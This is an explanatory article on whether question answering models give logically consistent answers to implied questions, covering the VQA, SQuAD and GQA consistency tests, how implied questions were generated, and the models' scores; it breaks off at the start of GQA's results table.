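# Do question answering models agree with themselves? Consistency across logically implied questions

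## What does it mean for one answer to imply another?

A question answering system takes a question in ordinary language about an image, a passage of text or general knowledge and returns an answer. Researchers usually judge such a system by its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. Consistency is a separate property, meaning that the system's answers to related questions can all be true at once. A model that answers "red" to "What colour is the rose?" and "no" to "Is the rose red?" is inconsistent, and a reader can tell this without seeing the rose. In 2019 several groups of researchers built tests on this principle. *Are Red Roses Red?* (Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, 2019), the source of the rose example, applied it to two popular datasets, VQA and SQuAD.

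### The two tasks

Visual question answering, or VQA, is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu et al., 2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task and released a dataset of the same name. For each of 204,721 photographs from an existing collection and 50,000 clip-art scenes, crowd workers wrote three questions, such as "How many bikes are there?" or "Is this man crying?". Ten other workers answered each question, usually in a single word. A model's answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten gave the same answer, and partial credit if only one or two did.

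SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests reading comprehension. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, asked crowd workers to read a paragraph from Wikipedia, write up to five questions about it, and highlight the shortest stretch of text that answers each one. For a paragraph on the weather, one question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". The dataset holds 107,785 such question-answer pairs from 536 articles. A model sees no list of options and must pick its answer out of the paragraph, so an answer is always a span of words in the text. (A later version, SQuAD 2.0, adds over 50,000 questions that the paragraph does not answer, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) records.)

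Both datasets score each question alone, so their scores don't show whether a model's answers contradict each other. Ribeiro and his co-authors give the example of a VQA model that correctly answered "1" to "How many birds?". For the same image, it answered "no" to "Is there 1 bird?", "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" and "no" to "Are there any birds?". Together, these answers imply that there are one, two and no birds. Only the original question is in the dataset, so the model gets full marks.

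Adding the related questions to the test set would not reveal inconsistency if the score remained an average. Suppose a test has 100 photographs of red roses and asks two questions about each, "What colour is the rose?" and "Is the rose red?". One model answers "red" and "yes" for 50 photographs, and "white" and "no" for the other 50. A second model answers "red" and "no" for all 100. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but only the second contradicts itself, and it does so on every photograph. Ray, Sikka and colleagues (2019), in *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, made the same criticism of real systems, using a balloon as the example, and noted that VQA models lacked consistency despite improving steadily over the years.

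### Question-answer pairs as propositions

Logic deals with propositions, which are statements that are true or false. Neither the question "What colour is the rose?" nor the answer "red" is a proposition alone, but together they state that the rose is red. This conversion can be automated, and *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) presents a system that turns "Who called Taylor?" and "Liz" into "Liz called Taylor". Yes/no questions are easier to convert. "Is it winter?" becomes "It is winter" if the answer is "yes" and "It is not winter" if the answer is "no".

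*Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* (Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman, 2023) bases its account on this step. In this scheme, a model accepts a question-answer pair when the model's answer to the question matches the answer in the pair, and rejects the pair otherwise. A model that answers "yellow" or "pink" therefore rejects the red-rose pair.

Ribeiro and his co-authors write an implication as (q, a) → (q′, a′), which means that if a is the answer to question q, then a′ must be the answer to question q′ about the same image or paragraph. The pair on the left is the sufficient condition, because its truth guarantees that the other is true. The pair on the right is the necessary condition, because the left pair cannot be true without it. For example, "What colour is the rose? red" is sufficient for "Is there a rose? yes". The reverse does not hold, since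 a picture may contain a yellow rose.

Implication sometimes runs both ways. "What colour is the rose? red" and "Is the rose red? yes" imply each other, so they are logically equivalent. Tascon-Morales and his co-authors treat an equivalence as two separate implications, and a model can violate either one. Rewording a question, for example as "What is the rose's colour?", also produces an equivalent pair, but one in which the answer stays the same.

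Two propositions are mutually exclusive if they cannot both be true, such as "The rose is red" and "The rose is white". If the rose is red, the implied question is "Is the rose white?" and the expected answer is "no". This implication also holds in only one direction, since a rose that is not white may be yellow.

Ribeiro and colleagues also use the names equivalence, necessary condition and mutual exclusion for their three kinds of implied yes/no question in VQA. From "What colour is the couch? blue", for instance, they derive "Is the couch blue? yes" as the equivalence, "Is the couch orange? no" as the mutual exclusion, and "Is there anything blue in the picture? yes" as the necessary condition. Logically, all three kinds of implied pair are necessary conditions, but Ribeiro and colleagues use that label only for questions that ask whether something is present.

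Most pairs of questions about an image have none of these relations. Tascon-Morales et al. give the example of "Is it nighttime? yes" and "Is there a bench in the image? no". Knowing whether one is true doesn't help determine whether the other is, so no combination of answers is inconsistent.

Implied answers need not be "yes" or "no", and they may need more than one premise. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), models look at objects made of coloured blocks and count the blocks of each colour. A full set of counts implies how many colours there are and which is the most common, but the most common colour doesn't imply the counts. In *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), models explore photographs of real rooms and are asked for two distances and a comparison between them. If the washing machine is 1.1 metres from the oven and 1.7 metres from the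 stool, the two distances together imply that the oven is closer, though neither does alone.

### The truth table

Let pair 1 be "What colour is the rose? red" and pair 2 be "Is the rose white? no". A model can accept or reject each pair, which gives four combinations. The table shows one possible set of answers for each.

| Answer to "What colour is the rose?" | Answer to "Is the rose white?" | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | "Pair 1 implies pair 2" |
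|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | no | true | true | respected |
| red | yes | true | false | **violated** |
| yellow | no | false | true | respected |
| white | yes | false | false | respected |

A model violates an implication only when it accepts the sufficient condition and rejects the necessary one, which here happens only in the row with "red" and "yes". In the last two rows, the model gives another colour, so its answer about whiteness cannot violate the implication, which concerns only red roses.

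If the two pairs are equivalent, the third row of the table is also forbidden. For example, if pair 2 is "Is the rose red? yes", a model that answers "yellow" and then "yes, it is red" violates the implication from pair 2 back to pair 1. For the night and the bench, all four rows are allowed.

The table covers only one implication, so a model may satisfy it and still contradict itself. For example, the model might say the rose is yellow and then answer "yes" to "Is the rose white?". Both pairs are false, so the rule about red roses still holds, but a yellow rose is not white. To catch this contradiction, a test needs another implication that starts from "yellow".

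Two statements can pass the table for some images without one implying the other. "It is night" and "There is a bench" are both true of a photograph of a bench at night, as in the top row, but other photographs show a night without a bench. Pair 1 implies pair 2 only if no image can fit the row where pair 1 is true and pair 2 is false.

### Consistent and correct

If two answers are inconsistent, at least one is wrong. If both were right, the image would make pair 1 true and pair 2 false, which the implication rules out for every image. A tester can therefore tell without an answer key that the model has made a mistake, but not which answer is wrong. If a model answers that the rose is red and also that it is white, the rose may be red, white, or yellow, and if it is yellow, both answers are wrong. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found no contradictions in any set of linked answers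 that were all correct.

The guarantee is about truth, which can differ from what a dataset marks as correct. Agrawal and colleagues note that "white", "tan" and "off-white" may all be correct answers to one question. A model that calls a sofa white and then answers "yes" to "Is the sofa off-white?" has contradicted itself only if each object has exactly one colour name. VQA's scoring rule even gives full marks to either "yes" or "no" when five workers gave each answer.

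SQuAD has a similar difficulty because its answers are open-ended. Ribeiro and his co-authors describe a paragraph in which Zhenjin, Kublai's eldest son, dies in 1285, before his father. A model correctly answered "1285" to "When did Zhenjin die?" and then "Kublai" to "Who died in 1285?". Two people can die in the same year, so these answers contradict each other only if the second question has a single answer. Answering "no" to "Did Zhenjin die in 1285?" would have contradicted the first answer without that assumption.

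Consistent answers are not necessarily correct. If a model is shown a red rose, says it is white, and then answers "yes" to "Is the rose white?", its answers are consistent but both wrong. Tascon-Morales and his co-authors found this in medical images as well. For one photograph of a retina, two of the systems they compared gave consistent but wrong answers to a question about the stage of a disease and a related question about its signs.

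They also measured how far accuracy and consistency can diverge. They took LXMERT, a model trained on images and text together, and tested it on questions that call for reasoning, each accompanied by simpler questions about what the image shows. Its accuracy was 75.10%, and its consistency, here the share of implications that its answers did not violate, was 76.24%. They then searched for contradictory pairs of yes/no answers and reversed the second answer in each. This raised consistency to 87.56% but lowered accuracy to 65.82%, because reversing an answer removes the contradiction even when that answer was correct. Reversing the first answer instead lowered accuracy to 73.81% and consistency to 71.94%, perhaps because one answer can take part in several implications.

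Tascon-Morales and colleagues call implication an intrinsic property of the question-answer pairs, which means it doesn't depend on the model. If a rose is red, it isn't white, even if a model misidentifies the color or never receives the image. A tester can therefore fix the implications before running any model and use the same ones to test every model, or people.

This also suggests a way to check an implication. If it holds for every image, a person should be able to answer the implied question without seeing the image. Ribeiro and his co-authors ran this check on 100 implied questions for each dataset, mixed with 100 control questions about the same images or paragraphs. Workers saw only the original question and its answer, and could abstain. A worker told that there are four zebras, for instance, should be able to answer "Are there any zebras?" but can only guess at "Is this scene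 taken in the wild?". For VQA, workers answered 99% of the implied questions and 13% of the controls, and 97% of their answers to implied questions were correct. For SQuAD, they answered 95% and 4%. Most of the generated implications are therefore sound, but each of the few errors could make a correct model look inconsistent.

### Implications that need world knowledge

If a question asks for a single colour, "red" implies "not white" by the meaning of the words. This is strict implication. "Is this a vegetarian pizza? yes" implies "Is there pepperoni on the pizza? no" only if we also know that pepperoni is meat. Agrawal and colleagues listed "Is this a vegetarian pizza?" among the questions that call for knowledge beyond the image. When Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to write their own implications, some of these also relied on common sense. For example, one worker derived "Do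 the buses have 2 levels? yes" from "What type of buses are these? double decker".

This distinction matters because a contradiction guarantees at least one wrong answer only if the fact linking the two answers always holds. Tascon-Morales and his co-authors use examples where it does and examples where it doesn't, without separating them. "Winter" as the season and "yes" to "Is it the middle of summer?" cannot both be right. But snow on the ground in the middle of summer is only unusual, and a photograph from a high mountain could show it. They also treat "vegetarian" and "no meat" as equivalent. Vegetarian implies no meat, but whether no meat implies vegetarian depends on whether anchovies count as meat.

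Asking people to answer without the image does not separate the two kinds of implication, because people still use what they know about buses and pizzas. But a model's failures on the two kinds need different diagnoses. A model that calls a rose red and then white has failed to connect two of its own answers. A model that calls a pizza vegetarian and then reports pepperoni on it may have made the same mistake, but it may also have misread the topping or never learned what pepperoni is.

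## How were implied questions generated for VQA and SQuAD, and how did models answer them?

VQA and SQuAD together contain hundreds of thousands of questions, too many to write implied questions for by hand. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a program that takes a question and its correct answer and produces new question-answer pairs that follow from them. The program uses hand-written rules about English grammar and several existing language tools, but does not use the image or the paragraph. Each dataset needed its own rules because a VQA model can answer "yes" or "no", while a SQuAD model can only pick words out of the paragraph.

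### Turning a VQA answer into a yes/no question

The VQA rules rely on a dependency parser, a program that identifies the main verb of a sentence, its subject and object, and the words that belong to each. Take the question "What room is this?" with the answer "bathroom". In outline, the generator derives the logically equivalent question as follows:

1. The parser finds the verb "is", its subject "this", and the phrase that asks for the answer, "what room".
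2. The generator puts the answer in place of that phrase, which gives the rough statement "this is bathroom".
3. A 4-gram language model supplies the missing "a". Such a model scores a sentence by how common its runs of up to four words are in ordinary text, and "this is a bathroom" scores better than "this is bathroom".
4. The generator moves "is" to the front. The result is "Is this a bathroom?", with the answer "yes".

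When a question has no verb that can move to the front, the generator adds a form of "do". For example, "Who painted the wall? man" becomes "Did the man paint the wall? yes".

The generator uses simpler rules of thumb for necessary conditions. If the question begins with "How many" and the answer is a number, the implied question is whether there are any of those things, so "How many birds? 1" gives "Are there any birds? yes". If the answer is a noun, the implied question is whether that thing is in the picture.

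Mutual exclusion questions are harder to generate because the generator has to find a wrong but plausible answer. It uses WordNet, a database of English words that links each word to its opposites and to broader and narrower terms. For example, it can go from "bathroom" to a broader term such as "room", then to the narrower term "kitchen", and produce the question "Is this a kitchen?" with the answer "no".

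When the answer is a number, the generator adds one to it, so "How many birds? 1" gives "Are there 2 birds? no". Adding is safer than subtracting because the new answer is "no" on any reading, whereas a person who sees three birds might reasonably say "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?"

The table shows what the generator produced for four VQA questions. The last three come from a random sample that Ribeiro and colleagues published.

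| Original pair | Logical equivalence (yes) | Necessary condition (yes) | Mutual exclusion (no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What room is this? bathroom | Is this a bathroom? | Is there a bathroom in the picture? | Is this a kitchen? |
| How many toppings are on this pizza? 2 | Are 2 toppings on this pizza? | Are any toppings on this pizza? | Are 3 toppings on this pizza? |
| What material is the building in the back, made of? brick | Is the building in the back, made of brick? | Is there a brick in the picture? | Is the building in the back, made of stone? |
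| What is on the top of the clock tower? cross | Is the cross on the top of the clock tower? | Is there a cross in the picture? | Is the area on the top of the clock tower? |

The rules work poorly in the last two rows. The brick rule treats a building material as an object, although the answer "yes" is still correct. The clock tower question is barely grammatical, and it isn't clear that the right answer is "no". The test counts a model that answers "yes" to it as inconsistent, even though the model has hardly contradicted itself.

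The rules produced at least one implied question for 67.3% of the VQA questions. They produced a logical equivalence for 56.8%, a necessary condition for 50.2% and a mutual exclusion for 34.6%. Questions with at least one implied question had about two of the three types on average.

Yes/no questions account for much of the gap. In *IQ-VQA*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2020) applied the same rules to version 2.0 of the VQA dataset. They obtained implied questions for about 60% of it and found the rules weakest on yes/no questions. One reason is that the equivalent of "Is this a Christian home? yes" is the question itself, so there is nothing to convert. For that question, the 2019 generator produced only "Is this a home? yes" and "Is this an unchristian home? no".

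### Asking for another part of the same fact in SQuAD

A SQuAD model can't answer "Did Zhenjin die in 1285?" with "yes" unless that word is in the paragraph. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore asked for a different part of the fact stated by the original question-answer pair. Their generator turns the pair into a statement with QA2D, the system from *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*. It then parses the statement, removes one part, and asks for that part.

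For example, a paragraph on oxygen comes with the question "When was liquid oxygen developed for commercial use?" and the answer "1895". Together they form the statement "Liquid oxygen was developed for commercial use in 1895." The parser marks "liquid oxygen" as the subject and "commercial" as an adjective that describes "use". Replacing the subject with a question word gives "What was developed for commercial use in 1895?", with the answer "liquid oxygen". Replacing the adjective gives "Liquid oxygen was developed for which use in 1895?", with the answer "commercial". Replacing "1895" would only restore the original question.

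The generator can also remove a direct object or the contents of a prepositional phrase. It turned "Who designed the plaster work in the Art Library? Reuben Townroe" into "What did Reuben Townroe design in the Art Library? plaster work" and "Where did Reuben Townroe design the plaster work? Art Library". It chooses between "who", "when" and "where" using a tagger that recognises names, places and dates. For instance, if the missing part is "in" followed by a date, the question word is "when".

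These rules covered 73.2% of SQuAD questions. Prepositional phrases yielded implied questions for 46.1% of the original questions, adjectives for 29.7%, subjects for 29.3% and direct objects for 10.0%.

Converting a question and answer to a statement can introduce errors. QA2D has a rule-based version and a neural version trained on statements written by crowd workers. On SQuAD, the rule-based version matched a human-written statement word for word 45% of the time, and the neural version 53%. That measure is strict because a fact can usually be worded well in several ways, but some of the mismatches are errors. From "When was Madonna born?" and "August 16, 1958", the rule-based version produced "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958", while the neural version correctly wrote "on". Ribeiro and colleagues don't specify which version they used. The *QA2D* code page offers only the rule-based version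 and lists the neural one as "coming soon".

Errors at this step carry through to the question. One SQuAD question asks how the fees at a certain group of South African schools compare with those at other schools, and the answer is "much higher". The generator turned this into a garbled question that ends "compare to those at which schools by much higher?" *Using contradictions improves question answering systems*, a 2022 paper, reports that a newer conversion model trained on the QA2D data made errors too. It struggled with long or complicated questions and often left the answer out of the statement.

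### Did the implied questions make sense to people?

Ribeiro and colleagues required each generated question-answer pair to have a well-formed question and a correct answer, and to follow from the original pair. They used crowd workers to check each requirement.

Five workers rated each question in a random sample of 100 implied and 100 original questions from each dataset. They scored grammar and naturalness from 1 to 5, and judged whether the answer was correct given the image or paragraph. Average scores for the implied questions were nearly the same as for the originals. Matching the originals is less demanding than it sounds, because they are often rough themselves. For example, one VQA question in the published sample reads "What kind of headwater is the man on the left wearing?", and the answer is "headband".

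One test checked the implication itself by showing workers only the original question-answer pair. Five workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted.

| | VQA, implied | VQA, control | SQuAD, implied | SQuAD, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that workers answered | 99% | 13% | 95% | 4% |
| Correct, among those they answered | 97% | 77% | 97% | 50% |

The control columns show that workers usually abstained when the original question-answer pair didn't determine the answer. The few questions they did answer were mostly ones where a guess is reasonable.

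For VQA, this is good evidence that the implied questions are sound. The sample is small, so an error rate of 3 in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 9%, but even 9% is far below the models' failure rates.

For SQuAD, passing the test shows that the expected answer is true, but not that it is the only true answer. A worker who has seen only "When did Zhenjin die? 1285" will answer "Who died in 1285?" with "Zhenjin", because no other name is available. A model is given the whole paragraph, which may mention somebody else who died that year.

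In one case from the published sample, the paragraph describes Tesla's move to Budapest in 1881 to work under Ferenc Puskás at the Budapest Telephone Exchange. The original question is "Which company did Tesla work for in 1881?" and the implied one is "Who worked for the Budapest Telephone Exchange?", with "Tesla" as the only accepted answer. On the natural reading of the sentence, "Ferenc Puskás" is just as good an answer, so a model that gives it fails the test without contradicting itself.

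VQA's implied questions mostly avoid this problem because they name the candidate answer and ask for "yes" or "no".

### Scores on VQA

To score a model, Ribeiro and colleagues took the original questions that it answered correctly, generated the implied questions, and counted how many of those it also answered correctly:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{implied questions the model answers correctly}}{\text{implied questions derived from its correct answers}}$$

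The three VQA models tested date from 2017 and 2018. SAAA was a simple baseline, Count had a component for counting objects, and BAN (bilinear attention networks) related words to parts of the image in a more elaborate way. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy on VQA | Logical equivalence | Necessary condition | Mutual exclusion | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAAA | 61.5 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 72.7 |
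| Count | 65.2 | 81.2 | 92.0 | 42.8 | 75.0 |
| BAN | 64.5 | 73.1 | 87.3 | 50.4 | 72.5 |

On average, the models gave wrong answers to a quarter or slightly more of the questions implied by their own correct answers. More accurate models were not reliably more consistent. BAN was three points more accurate than SAAA but almost equally consistent.

Ribeiro and colleagues took averages of 75% or less as a sign that the models lacked real comprehension of the concepts behind many of their correct answers. The averages alone are poor evidence for this because of how the correct answers split between "yes" and "no". Goel and colleagues note that the correct answer to the logical equivalences and necessary conditions in their training data is "yes". In the 2019 samples, too, the correct answer is "no" only for mutual exclusions. A program that ignored the image and answered "yes" to every implied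 question would therefore score 100% on two types and 0% on the third. If the three types occur in proportion to their coverage, its average would be about 76%, slightly above the best of the three models.

All three models did well on the types of implied question where the answer was "yes" and badly on those where it was "no". Guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50% accuracy, and SAAA and Count did worse than that on mutual exclusion. The models would produce this pattern if they leaned towards "yes" whatever the question. The VQA data could encourage this, since earlier work cited by Ribeiro and colleagues found that answering "yes" to every VQA question that starts with "Do you see a" is right 87% of the time.

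A model that answers "one" when asked how many birds there are and "yes" when asked if there are two has contradicted itself, even if a bias towards "yes" caused the second answer. However, the high scores on necessary conditions may be due as much to this bias as to any ability to connect the questions.

Ribeiro and colleagues also had crowd workers write implied questions from the original question-answer pairs, without seeing the image, and collected 3,277 for VQA. The three models scored between 72.3% and 73.8% on these, close to their scores on the generated questions, so stilted wording does not explain the failures either. The workers' questions included patterns that the rules never produce, such as comparisons and numbers written as words. They also included negations, on which all the models were very inconsistent.

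### One bird, then two

Models did worst on questions that add one to a correct number. A model that correctly answers "1" to "How many birds?" should then answer "no" to "Are there 2 birds?". SAAA got such questions right 35.3% of the time, BAN 32.2% and Count 22.4%. Count has a component made for counting, yet it often accepted the wrong number after giving the right one.

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a probable explanation from the training data, which they did not test. Numbers appear in 12.3% of VQA's answers but in only 0.3% of its questions, so the models were often trained to produce a number but almost never to read one in a question.

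The explanation is plausible, and it can account for scores below 50%, which ignorance alone would not. A model that ignores the "2" in "Are there 2 birds?" is answering something close to "Are there birds?", and the answer to that is "yes". A general lean towards "yes" can't be the whole cause, because each model did worse on the number questions than on mutual exclusions overall, by 7 points for SAAA, 18 for BAN and 20 for Count.

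At least one example suggests that models don't always ignore the number in a question. The model in the 2019 paper's opening example answered "no" to "Is there 1 bird?" and "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?". Both answers were wrong, but a model that always ignored the number would have answered "yes" to both questions. One example can't show how common such answers are.

Separate scores for equivalences that contain a number would have shown whether models were using it, because a model that ignored numbers would pass nearly all of them. Training a model on extra questions with numbers, and changing nothing else, would have tested the cause directly. Ribeiro and colleagues did retrain models on implied questions, and consistency rose, but the training data included all three types of implied question, so the result can't isolate the effect of the numbers.

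### Scores on SQuAD

For SQuAD, the study tested four reading-comprehension models. Two were versions of BiDAF, one of them with ELMo embeddings, a richer way of representing words. The F1 column shows how closely the models' answers to the original questions matched the correct ones in wording, with penalties for both missing and surplus words. The other columns show consistency scores in per cent.

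| Model | F1 on SQuAD | Subject | Direct object | Adjective | Prepositional phrase | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.9 | 70.6 | 65.9 | 75.1 | 72.4 | 72.1 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 81.3 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| R-Net | 79.5 | 68.5 | 67.0 | 74.7 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| Mnemonic Reader | 81.5 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 75.8 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

The averages are within two points of each other, and accuracy is again a poor predictor of consistency. Mnemonic Reader beat the plain BiDAF by 3.6 points in F1 but only 0.1 points in consistency.

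Every model did worst on questions about direct objects, such as "What did Denmark join in 1972?". Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that only about 12% of SQuAD's training questions ask for something in the object position, against 53% for the subject position, and suggested that this might deserve further study. But frequency in training can't be the main factor, because questions about the subject are by far the most common in training, and all four models did worse on them than on questions about adjectives and prepositional phrases. One possible reason is that questions about the subject, like the ones about Zhenjin and Tesla, are especially likely to have several true answers.

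The scoring rule, by contrast, can make models look more consistent than they are. Because SQuAD answers can vary in length, the study counted an answer as consistent if it overlapped at all with the expected one. If the expected answer is "oxidative phosphorylation", then "phosphorylation" passes, and so does a whole sentence that contains the phrase. A model that always returned the entire paragraph would be perfectly consistent by this measure, though its F1 would be very low. The models in the study had learned to give short answers, so the real effect is probably much smaller, but nobody reported scores under a stricter rule.

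Questions with several true answers therefore make models look less consistent on SQuAD than they are, while generous matching makes them look more consistent. Without an estimate of either effect, a figure such as 72% can't be read as the share of implications that a model respects. The models scored between 66.5% and 70.7% on implied questions that crowd workers wrote, somewhat lower than on the generated ones, so at least the overall result doesn't depend on the generator's odd phrasing.

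### Only correct answers count

On both datasets, the test starts from questions that the model answered correctly. Because the first answer is known to be right, any error must be in its answer to the implied question, provided that question is sound.

Testing consistency only on correctly answered questions also excludes more than a third of the VQA models' answers, since their accuracy was between 61% and 65%. If a photograph shows three birds, and a model answers "2" and then answers "no" to "Are there 2 birds?", it clearly contradicts itself, but its score doesn't change. The generator needs only a question and an answer, so it could have derived implied questions from the models' wrong answers too.

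Another consequence is that each model is tested on a different set of implied questions. Count answered more original questions correctly than SAAA, so its test included implied questions about images that SAAA's did not. If those images were harder, Count's 2.3-point lead understates the difference. A fair comparison would use only the original questions that all the models answered correctly, but the study doesn't report those scores.

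### Has anyone repeated the test?

Goel and colleagues came closest in 2020, when they generated 255,682 implied questions from the validation set of VQA 2.0 and scored three models on them, again counting only original questions that the model had answered correctly. Average consistency was 65.3% for BUTD, 69.0% for BAN and 70.0% for Pythia. BUTD won the annual VQA competition in 2017 and Pythia won it in 2018, so these models are from the same generation as those in the 2019 study.

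BAN appears in both studies, which gives some idea of how stable the scores are. In 2019 it scored 73.1% on logical equivalence, 87.3% on necessary conditions and 50.4% on mutual exclusion. In 2020 it scored 67.1%, 77.6% and 61.1%. The 2020 scores were lower where the right answer was "yes" and higher where it was "no", as one would expect if the 2020 copy answered "yes" less often. The cause is uncertain, because the two groups trained their copies separately and may not have used identical questions. Still, shifts of 6 to 11 points in the same architecture suggest that small differences between models in the 2019 table mean little.

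The 2019 scores come from small networks trained on VQA or SQuAD itself. Current systems are mostly vision-language models, which are large language models that also take images as input, and no one appears to have published results for any of them on the 2019 questions. Researchers have built new tests instead. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* cites the 2019 study as an earlier consistency check but uses its own linked questions about coloured blocks. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) uses pairs of logically equivalent questions that annotators checked against each image. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) starts from multiple-choice questions and asks the model separately whether each option is right.

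Ribeiro and colleagues published their generated questions and code, so a rerun would need no new data. But the questions have been public for seven years, so a recent model may have been trained on them and their answers.

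## How does GQA measure consistency?

The rules for VQA and SQuAD start from questions that people wrote, and many of the garbled implied questions come from misreading those originals. Software that writes the questions itself can record what each one means. Hudson and Manning (2019) used this approach in *GQA* to generate 22,669,678 questions about 113,018 photographs. They linked questions about the same photograph when the answer to one determines the answer to another. These links can be used to score the consistency of any model that answers the questions.

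### From a photograph to a question

Each photograph in GQA has a scene graph, which lists the objects in the image, their attributes and the relations between them. For a red apple on a white table, the graph contains an apple marked "red", a table marked "white" and an arrow labelled "on" from the apple to the table.

Most of the graphs come from Visual Genome, an earlier collection in which people described images in their own words. Hudson and Manning merged synonyms, fixed typing errors and reduced the vocabulary to 1,740 kinds of object, 620 attributes and 330 relations. They arranged these in a hierarchy, so that an apple counts as a fruit, and deleted odd relations such as a hand "hugging" a bear. They also added positions, such as which of two objects is further to the left. Crowd workers produced about 5,000 new graphs for the test set, and these have not been made public.

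A generator then fills in 524 question patterns from the graph. Hudson and Manning wrote 250 of the patterns by hand and derived the other 274 from VQA questions. An object slot can hold a single word or a longer description such as "the apple to the left of the white refrigerator", so a simple pattern can produce a question that takes several steps to answer.

Questions whose answer is "no" need a wrong but plausible detail, as the mutual exclusions for VQA did. For a red apple, the generator might ask "Is the apple green?". It avoids details too close to the truth, such as pink for something orange, which reduces the problem of near-synonyms like "white" and "off-white".

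A model could guess many of the answers from the question alone. For example, it could guess that a tomato is red because most tomatoes are. Hudson and Manning therefore removed some of the questions with common answers, and they also removed questions that nearly repeated others. This left 1.7 million "balanced" questions, about 15 per photograph compared with about 200 in the full set. GQA computes accuracy on the balanced questions only, but it uses both sets to measure consistency.

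### The program behind each question

Every question carries a functional program, the sequence of operations that leads to its answer. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", the program is:

```
select: table → filter: white → relate(subject, on): apple → query: color
```

The operations run from left to right on the scene graph:

1. *Select* finds the tables.
2. *Filter* keeps the white one.
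3. *Relate* follows the "on" relation from the table to the apple that is on it.
4. *Query* reads off the apple's colour.

Two differently worded questions can share a program, and a program's grammar is unambiguous, so software can compare the questions' meanings without parsing English.

The paper's appendix lists 23 question types, each with a program template. The table gives seven of them with the paper's examples. The last column shows what an answerer could say about each if it knew only that the picture contains one apple, which is red.

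| Type | Example | Outline of the program | Answer, given one red apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| queryAttr | What color is the apple? | select, query | red |
| verifyAttr | Is the apple red? | select, verify | yes |
| chooseAttr | Is the apple green or red? | select, choose | red |
| exist | Is there an apple in the picture? | select, exist | yes |
| verifyAttrs | Is the apple red and shiny? | select, verify twice, and | unknown |
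| existRel | Is there an apple on the black table? | select, relate, exist | unknown |
| twoSame | Does the shirt and the flower have the same color? | select twice, same | unknown |

Implication again runs one way, since "Is the apple red and shiny? yes" does settle that the apple is red.

### From one answer to everything that follows

Hudson and Manning defined direct entailment rules between types of program. For example, a rule might lead from a question that asks for a colour to one that checks a colour. The rules also apply to each implied question and its answer, so applying them repeatedly until no new questions appear gives the full set of questions implied by the original question-answer pair.

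Their worked example begins with "Is there a red apple to the left of the white plate?" and the answer "yes". They list several questions that this settles, and one way to derive three of them is as follows:

1. If one object is to the left of another, the second is to the right of the first. Swapping the two objects and changing "left" to "right" gives "Is the plate to the right of the apple?", with the answer "yes".
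2. An apple is a fruit, so replacing the word with its broader category gives "Is there a red fruit to the left of the plate?", again with the answer "yes".
3. Step 1 has already placed the white plate to the right of the apple. Hiding the plate's name and asking for it gives "What is the white thing to the right of the apple?", with the answer "plate".

The third question depends on a fact that the first rule produced, so one round of rules is not enough. Relations also have opposites. If X is above Y, then Y is below X and X is not below Y, so one fact about position can imply the answer "yes" to some questions and "no" to others.

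Swapping left and right is valid for any two positions in a picture, but some other steps depend on what else the picture contains. The question about the white thing has a single answer only if nothing else to the right of the apple is white, and "the apple" assumes that there is only one. Visual Genome doesn't label every object, so where a question relies on an object being unique or absent, Hudson and Manning ran object detectors over the image to confirm it. They also avoided questions about relations that often have several valid answers, such as what is on a table.

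A "no" to the same opening question would imply much less, because the apple might be green, on the other side of the plate, or missing.

GQA's links mostly connect facts that can be read directly from the scene graph. *Maintaining Reasoning Consistency in Compositional Visual Question Answering* (Jing, 2022) introduces a related dataset, GQA-Sub, that splits GQA's multi-step questions into simpler sub-questions.

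### The score

Let $Q$ be the set of questions that the model answered correctly, and $E_q$ the implied questions for question $q$ and its answer. The consistency score is

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\;\frac{\text{number of questions in } E_q \text{ that the model answers correctly}}{|E_q|}$$

The formula is undefined for a question with no implied questions, because the fraction becomes 0/0. *Evaluation code for GQA*, a copy of the official scoring script, skips such questions, so in practice $Q$ contains only correctly answered questions that have at least one implied question. The script also removes a question from its own list of implied questions, where it would always count as correct.

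Both GQA's score and the one Ribeiro and colleagues used start from correct answers. Ribeiro and colleagues pooled all the implied questions, while GQA scores each original question's implied questions separately and then averages those scores. Suppose a model answers two questions correctly. One implies a single question, which the model gets right, and the other implies nine, of which it gets three right. Pooling gives 4 out of 10, or 40%, while GQA's method averages 100% and 33% to get 67%.

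The script takes the original questions from the balanced set, but the implied questions can come from anywhere in the full set. This is necessary because balancing removed near-repeats, and an implied question is often a near-repeat of its source. As a result, many implied questions come from outside the balanced set, which was meant to make guessing harder.

Answers must match the official answer exactly. This is harmless for "yes" and "no", but a model that answers "plates" when the official answer is "plate" loses the point without contradicting itself.

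According to *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, measures like GQA's detect that related answers disagree but don't identify which answer is wrong or why. GQA's measure does identify the wrong answer, since the first answer already matches the key and the error must be in the other one. It doesn't identify the cause, because misreading the question and misreading the image lower the score by the same amount.

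### The first results

Hudson and Manning scored several baselines and two stronger models, BottomUp (which Goel and colleagues called BUTD) and MAC. MAC is designed to answer multi-step questions by attending to the question and the image in several rounds. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
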